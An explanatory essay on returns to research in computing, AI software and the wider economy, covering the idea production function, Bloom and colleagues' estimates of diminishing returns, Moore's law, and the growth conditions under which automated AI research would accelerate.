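# Returns to research in computing and AI compared with science and the economy as a whole

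## What does it mean for research to feed back on itself?

Returns to research are the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research effort yields. They matter to economists who study long-run growth because more capital alone cannot keep living standards rising. If every worker gets more machines but has the same know-how, output per worker rises for a while and then levels off. Lasting growth needs better technology, and much of that comes from research. Long-run growth therefore depends heavily on whether the same research effort yields more or less progress as knowledge accumulates.

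Whether existing knowledge makes the next advance easier or harder seems to depend on the field. Standard estimates suggest that it makes advances easier in semiconductors and harder in the economy as a whole, and that AI software is close to the dividing line. Economists often call these effects "positive" and "negative" feedback. The terms are confusing because chipmaking, for example, has positive feedback in one sense while its researchers get steadily less productive in another.

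### The idea production function

Most work on the question starts from one equation for technological progress, the idea production function:

gain in A per year = constant × S^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology. For a chip it might be the number of transistors, and for a farm the yield per acre. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity (TFP), which economists work out from the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. S is research effort, measured in researchers or the equivalent spending. The left-hand side is an absolute gain, such as the number of transistors added since last year, rather than a percentage.

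The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how research output changes when more people do research at the same time. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), by asking whether 50,000 researchers produce twice as much in a year as 25,000 would have. If they do, λ is 1. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or if the second 25,000 are less able than the first. Nobody has established its value. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the study behind most of the figures in this debate, take λ = 1 as their benchmark. They argue that measuring effort by spending, as they do, already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who are paid less. With λ at 0.75, the declines in research productivity they find shrink by roughly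 a quarter, and nearly all of them remain. They also mention an economist who allowed for a λ above 1 because researchers might help each other more than they get in each other's way.

The feedback exponent, φ, describes how the existing level of technology affects the next gain. Two opposing effects influence its value.

Past discoveries supply tools for new ones, which economists call standing on the shoulders of giants. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain earlier chips. Knowledge is unusually useful for further discovery because any number of people can use it at once, and even a patent doesn't stop them from learning from it. In an example from *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), nobody else may make a patented widget, but anyone may read the patent and learn something useful for designing a "wodget".

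However, researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which economists call fishing out. The remaining discoveries are harder, and researchers take longer to become ready to attempt them. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inventors are older than they used to be when they get their first patent, and that research teams have grown. An essay from Roots of Progress, a website about technological and economic progress, describes another mechanism. If research is a kind of random search in which a find counts only if it beats the best one so far, each success makes the next one harder to achieve.

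φ is the net result. Above zero, the tools win, and a team of a given size makes larger absolute gains as technology advances. At zero the two forces cancel, and a physicist today adds as much in a year as one a century ago. Below zero, fishing out wins. A negative φ doesn't mean that tools have stopped helping. In a later interview on The Inside View, a podcast about the future of AI, Trammell says that computers may still be helping researchers in that case, but the problems have become harder by more than the computers can make up.

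λ concerns the difference between a small team and a large one in the same year, while φ concerns the difference between two teams of the same size in different years. They are easy to confuse because "crowding" (λ) and "running out of ideas" (φ) both sound like diminishing returns. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea confuses them, and Trammell explains the distinction.

### Why Romer set φ to 1, and why Jones would not

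In Romer's model, both exponents are 1. The number of new designs per year is proportional to the number of skilled researchers multiplied by the stock of existing designs. An engineer today produces more than an equally schooled engineer did a hundred years ago only because today's engineer can draw on another century of solved problems, and this advantage grows in proportion to the stock. A research workforce of constant size can therefore keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever.

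Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the form that produces it largely because it was easy to analyze, and also because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. Whether they were diminishing was an empirical question that his kind of theory could not settle.

If φ = 1 and λ = 1, percentage growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so five times as many researchers should bring five times the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, compared this prediction with the record of the industrialized economies and found that it failed. According to the passage that Roots of Progress quotes, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, but the growth rate of income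 per head did not rise anything like fivefold.

Jones kept Romer's equation but let φ take values other than 1. With φ below 1, percentage growth stays constant only if the research workforce keeps growing. A permanent subsidy that adds researchers raises the growth rate permanently in Romer's version, but not in Jones's, where the long-run rate depends on things economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

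The record that Jones used is evidence against φ = 1, but it doesn't show whether φ is positive or negative, since both 0.5 and −2 would fit the broad pattern. If φ is 0.5, Romer's modern engineer is more productive in absolute terms than the engineer of a century ago, but by less than Romer assumed.

### Three tests

Divide both sides of the equation by A and the left-hand side becomes percentage growth:

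percentage growth = constant × S^λ × A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

β is the diminishing-returns parameter, and it is the number that Bloom and colleagues report. One can now put three different questions to the same field.

Test (a) is whether research productivity, defined as percentage growth divided by research effort, rises. With λ = 1, research productivity equals a constant times A^(−β), so it rises only if β is below 0, which means φ is above 1. In Romer's model β is exactly 0, so research productivity stays constant. With λ below 1, crowding alone lowers research productivity as the workforce grows, so the clean version of the test holds the number of researchers fixed. The test is demanding, and nearly every case that Bloom and colleagues examined fails it. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But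 Bloom and colleagues count an "idea" as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Test (b) is whether existing knowledge makes the next absolute gain easier, which requires φ above 0, or β below 1. This requirement is much weaker, because the gain only has to grow as A grows, not as fast as A.

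Suppose a research team of fixed size adds 10 units in a year to a technology standing at 100, for growth of 10%. Later, the technology stands at 200. If φ = 0.8, the team now adds 2^0.8 times as much, or 17.4 units. The absolute gain has risen by 74%, but percentage growth has fallen by 13%, to 8.7%. If φ = −2.1, the team adds 2.3 units, so the absolute gain has fallen by 77% and percentage growth by 88%. The first case passes test (b) but fails test (a), and the second fails both. The value 0.8 corresponds to the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for chips, and −2.1 is a figure for the whole economy that the host of The Inside View puts to Trammell.

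| φ | Absolute gain when A doubles, same team | Percentage growth when A doubles, same team | Percentage growth when A and the team both double (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100% | no change | +100% |
| 0.8 | +74% | −13% | +74% |
| 0 | no change | −50% | no change |
| −2.1 | −77% | −88% | −77% |

If nothing else changes, technology eventually grows roughly as the fifth power of time for the team with φ = 0.8, which is far faster than linear growth but slower than any exponential. For the team with φ = −2.1, it grows roughly as the cube root of time.

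Both teams therefore need more researchers to keep percentage growth steady. With λ = 1, each doubling of A requires 15% more researchers for the first team and about 8.6 times as many for the second. Economists summarize this with the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. The formula follows from the growth equation, because percentage growth stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows r times as fast as S. Here r is 5 for the first team and about 0.32 for the second.

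Test (c) is whether growth accelerates when the technology itself supplies the research effort. Up to this point the researchers have come from outside, as people do. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, running on a fixed stock of computers and doing the research that improves it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that matters. The amount of AI labor is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so with computing power fixed, S is proportional to A. Put A in place of S:

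percentage growth = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising, and if r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If β is zero or negative, growth accelerates for any positive λ and the ratio r stops being useful. In this equation, acceleration means hyperbolic growth, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen literally; they expect the model to stop fitting before then.

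Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for λ/β. The threshold is 1 for both, but their values can differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, Ord's r is 1.8 and λ/β is 5.

If a field passes test (c), β is less than λ. When λ is at most 1, β must then also be less than 1, so the field passes test (b) too. When λ is exactly 1, the two tests are equivalent, which is why the second and last columns of the table match. When λ is below 1, a field can pass (b) but fail (c). With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.3, for example, existing knowledge helps with the next gain, but r is only 0.71, and a self-improving technology would lose 13% of its growth rate with every doubling. When λ is above 1, growth can accelerate even if φ is slightly negative, so a field can pass (c) without passing (b). This is part of why Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*,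 leave open whether automating research would transform growth on its own. They make the answer depend on how well automated research runs in parallel.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Trammell, derive the same condition from elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of A on the next gain has elasticity φ. A also affects the capabilities of AI systems, which feed back into research, and the strength of this second path is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two paths add up to more than 1. When AI labor is proportional to A, the second path has strength λ, so the condition is φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to λ > β. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research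 Produce Explosive Growth?*, add further loops through other research sectors and through higher output that pays for more research. The combined strength of the loops again has to overcome diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues also write that the direct elasticity is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is consistent with the claim that semiconductors have positive feedback, because "below 1" refers to test (a), where the threshold is 1. A φ of 0.8 is below 1 but still above 0, though "well below" overstates the gap in that case.

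### What Trammell says about the sign

Trammell calls φ the "research feedback parameter" and uses the same sign convention in both interviews. Research feedback is positive if accumulated technology makes further progress easier on balance, and negative if the fishing-out effect is stronger.

On Hear This Idea in May 2021, Trammell said that estimates of φ were "substantially negative" wherever one looks. He revised this on The Inside View, saying he hadn't paid much attention to the point in the earlier interview. As he recalled the evidence then, φ varies a lot across industries and is negative for the economy as a whole, but it is positive for Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and perhaps for one other industry. When the host summarized this as φ being positive for AI and Moore's law, negative for other scientific work and negative on average, Trammell answered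 "exactly". But he immediately added that the positive value is only slight, that zero is well within the error bars, and that φ might be negative for AI even if it is positive for fitting more transistors on a chip. The interview therefore doesn't support a firm claim that feedback is positive in AI, since that claim came from the host and Trammell's own remarks leave the sign open.

The contrast between computing and the rest of science is therefore a claim about test (b), which is whether φ is above or below zero. It could hold even if research productivity is falling in every field, including chips, and it doesn't by itself establish that any field would accelerate if machines took over the research.

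Trammell does connect the sign of research feedback to acceleration. His "rule of thumb" is that self-improving AI can produce a singularity only if the feedback is positive. He imagines an AI system that spends a year on its own code and ends up twice as smart. If further progress is now more than twice as hard, the second year goes more slowly than the first. This is right when λ = 1, provided that "progress" means percentage progress. The system does twice the research, but a given percentage improvement takes 2^β times the work, so growth slows if β is above 1, that is, if φ is negative. When λ is below 1, a positive φ is still necessary but no longer enough. In the equation, if φ is negative and the number of scientists is constant, A keeps growing without bound, but ever more slowly, so Trammell is slightly wrong when he says on The Inside View that technology rises to an upper bound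 and gets stuck.

Another weakness of the sign of φ is that it depends on how technology is measured. If someone uses the square root of A instead of A, the percentage growth rate halves and β doubles. A field's φ of 0.3 then becomes −0.4, although the research itself hasn't changed. This doesn't affect test (a), because doubling β can't change its sign. It mostly doesn't affect test (c) either, because A there has to be whatever the supply of research effort is proportional to. In test (b), "positive" always means positive for a particular measure of progress, such as transistors per chip, bushels per acre or TFP.

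## How are returns to research measured and compared across industries?

To estimate β for a field, an economist needs to know how fast its technology has improved, how much money went into research, and what researchers were paid. Bloom and colleagues combine these figures in the same way for nearly every field they study. This method gives a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the US economy.

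### From spending to β

Researchers first choose a measure of progress. For chips, they use the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, or grown 35% a year, compounded continuously. For the whole economy, they use average growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. The official American series counts research spending as investment and subtracts its contribution from TFP, so they add that contribution back.

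Bloom and colleagues measure research effort using spending, which companies and statistical agencies record more reliably than the number of people doing research. They divide spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. This treats all the money as if it had paid for people, although some went on equipment and materials. For the whole economy, the spending figure is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and movies.

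Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages rise as technology improves. Suppose a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing by 2% a year, as in Romer's model. Their wages rise, so the research budget does too. Dividing growth by that budget would make research productivity seem to fall, even though the same number of people produced the same growth every year.

Research productivity follows from these two series, and β is the rate at which it falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. The 2017 working paper has these figures:

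| | Growth of technology per year | Growth of effort per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| US economy since the 1930s | about 1.5% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 3.4 | −2.4 |

In the version published in 2020, β for the economy is 3.1, which gives the φ of −2.1 mentioned on The Inside View.

β measures how much research productivity falls for a given amount of progress. It is far lower for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though research productivity has fallen faster in chips, because chips have progressed much further. Each 1% improvement in chip density has reduced research productivity by only about 0.2%.

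When growth is steady, the calculation becomes even simpler. Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so if growth doesn't change, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises. With λ = 1, this means

β = growth of effort ÷ growth of technology

β is below 1, and φ is positive, exactly when the technology grows faster than the effort spent on it. Chips pass easily, with 35% against 6.8%. The US economy fails, because effort has grown nearly three times as fast as TFP.

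### What the growth ratio assumes

The ratio is a special case of a more general relationship. If the idea production function holds, then at any moment

β × growth of technology = λ × growth of effort − growth of the growth rate

The last term is zero when growth is steady and negative when growth is slowing, so leaving it out during a slowdown makes β too low. For the US economy, the ratio alone would give 4.3/1.5, or about 2.9. The working paper's figure is 3.4 because the method based on research productivity accounts for the slowdown in TFP growth since the 1930s.

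The error can be much larger. In the earlier example of a fixed-size team with φ = −2.1, technology grows roughly as the cube root of time. Effort doesn't grow, so the ratio would give a β of 0 when the true value is 3.1. The ratio is only informative about a field in which effort and technology have both been growing for a long time.

It also assumes that λ is 1. With steady growth, β is proportional to λ. Chips would have a negative φ only if λ were above 5, which nobody proposes. The economy would have a positive φ only if λ were below about a third, which is low but harder to rule out. An error in λ doesn't affect the returns to research, r, because it changes λ and β in the same proportion, and r is the growth of technology divided by the growth of effort.

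Help from other fields is harder to account for. Advances in materials science, for instance, may improve chips although no chipmaker paid for them. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers can't explain their results, because outside help would raise measured research productivity, whereas they find that productivity falls. This supports their main claim well but leaves the sign of φ less certain. If outside help has been growing, chipmakers' own research must have become harder even faster than the figures suggest, so the true β is above 0.2 and the true φ is below 0.8. For φ to be as low as zero, outside help would have to raise a chip research team's output by about 28% a year, with the team and the existing technology held fixed, which seems like a lot.

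A narrow count of effort can also push β the other way, making it too high. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, point out that the number of specialists in a new field starts near zero and so grows very fast, while the broader group of researchers whose work is relevant grows more slowly. If the broader group drives progress, the narrow count exaggerates the growth of effort. Sometimes it isn't possible to determine which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has fallen enormously, but gave up because they couldn't assemble the research spending behind all the contributing technologies, including electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

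Research also takes time to produce results. A constant delay makes no difference if effort grows at a steady rate, because past effort grew as fast as current effort. But if the growth of effort has recently sped up, ignoring the delay makes the estimate of β too high, because it counts researchers whose results haven't arrived yet. Bloom and colleagues allow for a five-year delay in one of their semiconductor series.

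Errors in measuring technology affect β and φ differently. In their published paper, Bloom and colleagues argue that if statisticians miss the same amount of growth every year, the trend in research productivity hardly changes. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double every 10 to 15 years. But a constant error does change β. If American technology had grown by 2.5% a year rather than 1.5%, β would fall from 2.9 to 1.7. It would drop below 1 only if technology had grown by more than 4.3% a year.

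The uncertainty about TFP is even larger for some countries. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's TFP growth since 1978. One is 3.6% a year and the other is close to zero, mainly because they use different figures for output growth. Dividing these estimates by the growth of Chinese research effort would give a sizeable r in the first case and an r close to zero in the second.

### Does equipment need its own place in the equation?

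Economists can treat research capital as a separate input instead of converting it into an equivalent number of researchers. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) do this for the United States from 1968 to 2019 in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between research capital and research labor of about 0.7 to 0.8, which means that extra researchers are a poor substitute for missing equipment. They conclude that finding ideas takes more sophisticated equipment, and that a shortage of it has held research back.

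This would change the policy advice, since more investment in equipment could help where more hiring would not. But it doesn't obviously mean that research productivity is holding up. In their data, research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labor by 2.1%, so total inputs grow faster when both are counted than when only researchers are. For any given measure of output, research productivity then falls faster. Their more optimistic result depends largely on measuring output by patent applications.

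Capital might matter more in AI research than in other fields. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, calculate that equipment accounts for between 3% and 20% of research spending in most American science and engineering fields, and they estimate that deep learning research depends on capital much more heavily. If computing gets cheaper while wages rise, dividing the whole budget by wages understates the growth in real inputs, which would make the estimate of β too low.

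### Fitting the equation to the data

Instead of relying on average growth rates, one can fit the idea production function to a technology's whole history. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight-line relationship:

log of percentage growth = constant + λ × log of effort − β × log of technology

An ordinary linear regression can then estimate both exponents, but only if the technology never declines, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. The method therefore can't be used for American TFP, which fell between 1976 and 1983.

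Erdil and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. In maximum likelihood estimation, the economist adds random shocks to the equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. This works best with plenty of data and shocks that follow the assumed pattern. Bayesian estimation starts from a range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it. It can produce an estimate even from a single long-run growth rate, but that estimate depends heavily on the starting range.

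These methods can give very different results from the growth ratio. For one chess program, the ratio's estimate of r is nearly three times the maximum likelihood estimate. Erdil and colleagues also advise against the formula that Bloom and colleagues use, which compares research productivity at two dates, because random fluctuations at either date can distort the result. For American TFP, they think the formula is off by only a few percent, because each "date" is a decade and the comparison spans most of a century.

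However, better statistics can't easily separate λ from β. Between 1948 and 2014, American TFP grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. If both had grown at exactly those rates every year, λ = 1 with β = 3.65 would fit perfectly, but so would λ = 0.25 with β = 0.91. φ would be −2.65 in the first case and slightly positive in the second. Any pair with the same ratio would fit equally well, because the data would contain no year in which either effort or technology rose without the other.

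Real data are almost this smooth. The correlation between American TFP and the number of researchers is 0.974, so 67 annual observations are only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues estimate that β is 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ is 1.3 (standard error 0.8). Their estimate of r is much more precise. If λ is positive, r is about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), which is near the 0.32 implied by the published estimate.

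We can estimate from the data roughly how much extra research the economy needs in the long run to double its technology, but we can't tell whether that is because knowledge makes research harder or because researchers get in each other's way. With r at 0.25, φ is negative only if λ is above 0.25, so the claim of negative feedback across the economy needs an assumption about λ from another source.

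Earlier estimates vary. Besiroglu and colleagues reviewed the literature and took 0.5 for φ and 0.4 for λ, the exponent on research labor, as typical values. A φ of 0.5 for the economy would be above zero. Some of the studies that Erdil and colleagues survey measure ideas with patents rather than TFP, which could explain part of the difference between estimates, and a λ well below 1 could explain more of it.

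Erdil and colleagues also tested something more basic, whether the American figures show any effect of research effort on TFP, and got a p-value of 0.13. If λ were zero, meaning effort had no effect, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in eight, so the result doesn't rule out zero by the usual standards. With a λ of zero, TFP would have grown at roughly the same rate however many researchers there were, and the rise in their number would not be evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

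The test doesn't show that research does nothing for productivity, and I don't think many economists would conclude that from it. Two smooth upward trends contain very little information about cause and effect, so the test could easily miss a real effect. But the result does mean that the TFP estimates rest on a prior belief that measured research drives measured productivity. That belief seems much safer for chips, since it's hard to see what else would have made transistors smaller. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other fields.

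Even a strong statistical link between research effort and progress wouldn't show that the effort caused the progress, because money tends to go where progress looks likely. If companies hire more researchers when a field becomes promising, effort and progress rise together even if the extra researchers contribute little. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in the chess case and couldn't find a good one.

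### The choice of wage

The estimates also depend on which wage is used to convert research spending into effective researchers. Far more Americans go to college now than in the 1930s, so the average graduate may rank lower in ability relative to the whole population than in the 1930s. If so, average graduate earnings have risen more slowly than the pay of an equally able person, and dividing by them would exaggerate the growth of effective researchers and make β too high.

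Bloom, Jones and colleagues repeat the calculations with two other deflators in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019). When they assume that the relevant wage grew one percentage point a year faster than graduate earnings, β for the economy falls from 3.1 to 2.5. When they use GDP per person instead of a wage, it falls to 2.6. For chips, β stays at 0.2 with either deflator.

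The economy's β changes more because its technology grows so slowly. Lowering the growth of research effort by one percentage point reduces β by one point divided by the technology's growth rate, a reduction of about 0.6 for TFP and only 0.03 for chips. To bring the economy's β down to 1, the correct wage deflator would need to have grown about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than graduate earnings. After 85 years, it would be roughly 20 times as high as the series Bloom and colleagues used, so the choice of deflator can't reverse the sign of φ by itself.

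The number of full-time researchers in the United States follows nearly the same path as the spending-based measure of research effort, so counting people instead of spending gives a similar decline in research productivity. The decline is as large or larger when the count covers the rich countries of the OECD, with or without researchers in China and Russia.

Wages have another limitation, whichever series is used. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that pay may not fully correct for differences in talent, because the person an extra dollar brings into research may be less productive than the average researcher on similar pay.

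### How the yardstick changes φ

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, accepts that percentage improvements are getting harder to achieve but questions their use as the benchmark. The right benchmark depends on the question being studied.

The earlier square-root example follows from a general rule. If A is one measure of a technology and B = A^k is another, with k above zero, B always grows k times as fast as A for the same research effort, so

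β measured with B = β measured with A ÷ k

β keeps its sign, so test (a) is unaffected, but φ becomes 1 − β/k, which is positive only if k is greater than β. With a large enough k, any field has a positive φ, and with a small enough k, any field with a positive β has a negative one.

Other kinds of change can alter even the sign of β. If a fixed team makes a technology grow exponentially, β is 0. The logarithm of that technology grows linearly, so its percentage growth declines and its β is 1. Erdil and colleagues suggest applying the equation to a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. If a raw score doesn't, its logarithm or exponential might. Life expectancy, for example, has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than by a steady percentage. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in years of life and don't report a β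 for it.

The choice of measure can determine whether returns to research appear to rise or fall. In Growiec and colleagues' figures for the United States from 1968 to 2014, patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1% a year, but applications per researcher relative to the stock of patents in force fell by 1.3% a year. The trends differ because the first ratio measures absolute gains, as in test (b), and the second measures percentage gains, as in test (a).

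If we treat patents in force as the level of technology and assume λ = 1, these figures imply a φ of about 0.45. If we measure effort by spending and wages, φ is about 0.3. Using TFP gives a φ of −2.1 for the same economy, though part of the gap arises because Growiec and colleagues' measure of effort grows more slowly than Bloom and colleagues'. Patents are a questionable measure of technology because they expire, vary enormously in value and mean different things under different laws, but there is no particular reason to treat TFP as the natural unit of knowledge either.

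Converting TFP into units of labor is easy to justify, because growth models often measure technology by how much it multiplies labor. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use to explain their method, doubling the level of technology has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. Their economy-wide data, however, are for TFP, which measures the effect on output with both labor and capital held fixed. If labor receives 60% of income, TFP equals the labor-multiplying technology raised to the power 0.6, so doubling that technology raises output by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

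With a labor share of 0.6, converting from TFP to the labor measure therefore means k = 1/0.6, and β falls from 3.1 to 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86. Since β is still above 1, φ is still negative, but it rises from −2.1 to −0.86. φ would be positive only if labor's share were below about a third.

No single adjustment so far has changed the sign of φ for the economy, but together they come close. If we convert to labor units, add a percentage point a year to wage growth and set λ to 0.75, β is roughly 1.2. Based on these figures, I still think φ is probably negative for the economy, but I am less confident than I would be from the −2.1 estimate alone.

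Few people want transistors except for what they let a chip do, so progress in chips could be measured by usefulness instead of transistor density. If usefulness is transistor density to the power k, then β for usefulness is 0.2/k, and φ is positive as long as k is above 0.2. At k = 0.2, doubling the number of transistors makes a chip only 15% more useful, and usefulness grows by about 7% a year, the same rate as research effort. Given the other assumptions, φ is positive if usefulness has grown faster than that. Progress could also be measured by the TFP of the semiconductor industry, which gives a β of about 0.3 with either of the alternative wage deflators.

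Comparisons between industries also depend on the units used to measure progress. The estimate of diminishing returns is 3.1 for the economy and 0.2 for chips, a ratio of about 15. This doesn't mean that diminishing returns are 15 times as strong in the economy, because the first figure is per doubling of TFP and the second is per doubling of transistor density, and there is no reason to treat these as equal amounts of progress. The comparison is more meaningful if both technologies are measured in units that matter for the same purpose, such as the value they add to output or the research labor they can replace.

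### The right units for self-improvement

Test (c), on self-accelerating growth, requires a particular unit for A, because A can replace S only if doubling A doubles the available research labor. AI software meets this condition when its efficiency is measured as the number of AI researchers of a given quality that a fixed stock of computers can run.

More generally, suppose that the technology supplies research labor in proportion to A^m. The growth equation becomes

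percentage growth = constant × A^(λm − β)

Growth accelerates if λm > β. If an economist measures technology by B = A^m instead of A, the diminishing-returns parameter becomes β/m and the condition becomes λ > β/m, which is equivalent. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect whether growth accelerates, but one has to know m.

If AI systems running on a fixed number of chips did all chip research, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the pace of progress would depend on how much research labor each doubling of chip density added. If each doubling also doubled research labor, m would be 1 and progress would accelerate. If it added only 10%, m would be about 0.14, β/m would be about 1.45, and progress would slow down. The break-even point is a 15% increase. Transistor counts alone don't show whether the actual increase is above or below that.

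TFP is linked less directly to research labor, because better technology in the general economy doesn't itself produce researchers. Erdil and colleagues give an example in which capital does the research and the economy invests part of its output in more capital. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by 0.4%, a 1% increase in TFP eventually raises the capital stock by about 1.67% (1/0.6). So m is about 1.67, and growth accelerates if r, measured in TFP units, is above 0.6 rather than 1. The published estimate of 0.32 is below that threshold too.

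## What does Moore's law show?

The evidence for positive feedback in semiconductors comes from Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer's central processing chip doubles about every two years. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, report that the number rose from 3,500 in 1973 (Intel's 8008) to 134,000 in 1982 (Intel's 80286).

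Chipmakers often treat the next doubling under Moore's law as a target for their research programs, so if it gets harder to reach, they have a reason to hire more researchers. The pace of progress can therefore stay steady even as doublings get harder. Judging how hard they are requires measuring the research effort behind them.

### Counting the research behind a chip

Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring growth year by year, because the historical curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They use "density" and "transistors per chip" more or less interchangeably, although a bigger chip can hold more transistors at the same density. They mention other versions of Moore's law, such as computing performance per watt, but choose the transistor count because it is the original and most famous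 version.

With growth fixed at 35%, the estimate of β depends entirely on how fast research effort grew. The spending figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and cover 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. The accounts don't show how much of a research budget went into chips, which is a serious problem for a conglomerate like IBM or Toshiba, so Bloom and colleagues estimate that share from patents. If 30% of a company's American patents are in H01L, the international patent class for semiconductors, they count 30% of its research spending.

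They apply this rule in two ways. The "narrow" measure applies it to every company, including specialists like Intel. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so the narrow measure leaves out most of Intel's recent research. The "broad" measure counts all of the specialists' spending and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates. Some versions also halve the spending of conglomerates and of newer firms like Micron, which makes memory chips, because their semiconductor research may have little to do with processors.

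In the baseline estimate, research effort rose 18-fold, which gives a β of 0.2 (0.19 before rounding). Research productivity halved about every ten years.

### A steep fall with mild diminishing returns

In a 2018 summary by Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell faster for chips than for seeds, new drugs, the treatment of disease or the economy as a whole. However, chips had the lowest β of the fields for which they calculated one.

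The number of doublings accounts for the difference. With a β of 0.2, each doubling raises the research needed for the next by only 15%. But there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and 15% compounded 21 times is about 18-fold. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold after the 1930s, while TFP doubled less than twice.

Chips went through so many doublings partly because companies kept adding researchers. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the idea production function with a β of 0.2 implies that transistor counts would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of a few million-fold. Growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%, and research productivity would have fallen only 4-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies expanded chip research so much because semiconductors are a general-purpose technology, useful in almost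 every other industry.

In their critique of the case study, Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of transistors added to a chip each year was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher rose about 64,000-fold. They argue that if an "idea" adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, chip ideas have become vastly easier to find, which reverses the case study's conclusion.

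This seems a fair objection to the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", but it doesn't conflict with the estimate of β. In the idea production function with λ = 1, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^φ. For a 1.16 million-fold increase in A to raise that gain 64,000-fold, φ must be 0.79. Guzey and colleagues' figure and Bloom and colleagues' figure express the same fact, the first as an absolute gain and the second as a percentage.

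### What counts as chip research?

Bloom and colleagues report how much research productivity fell under several ways of adding up the spending. The values of β and φ in this table come from dividing each annual fall by 35%.

| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 0.84 |
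| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues put the rise in research effort at more than 75-fold, which would make β about 0.29. This fourfold revision between drafts is a reason to be careful with the 18-fold estimate, though it matters much less for φ.

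β changes so little because the growth of transistor counts is so large. If the true rise in effort were twice the estimate, β would go up by only about 0.05. For φ to fall to zero, effort would have to have risen as much as transistor counts did, which is a few million-fold.

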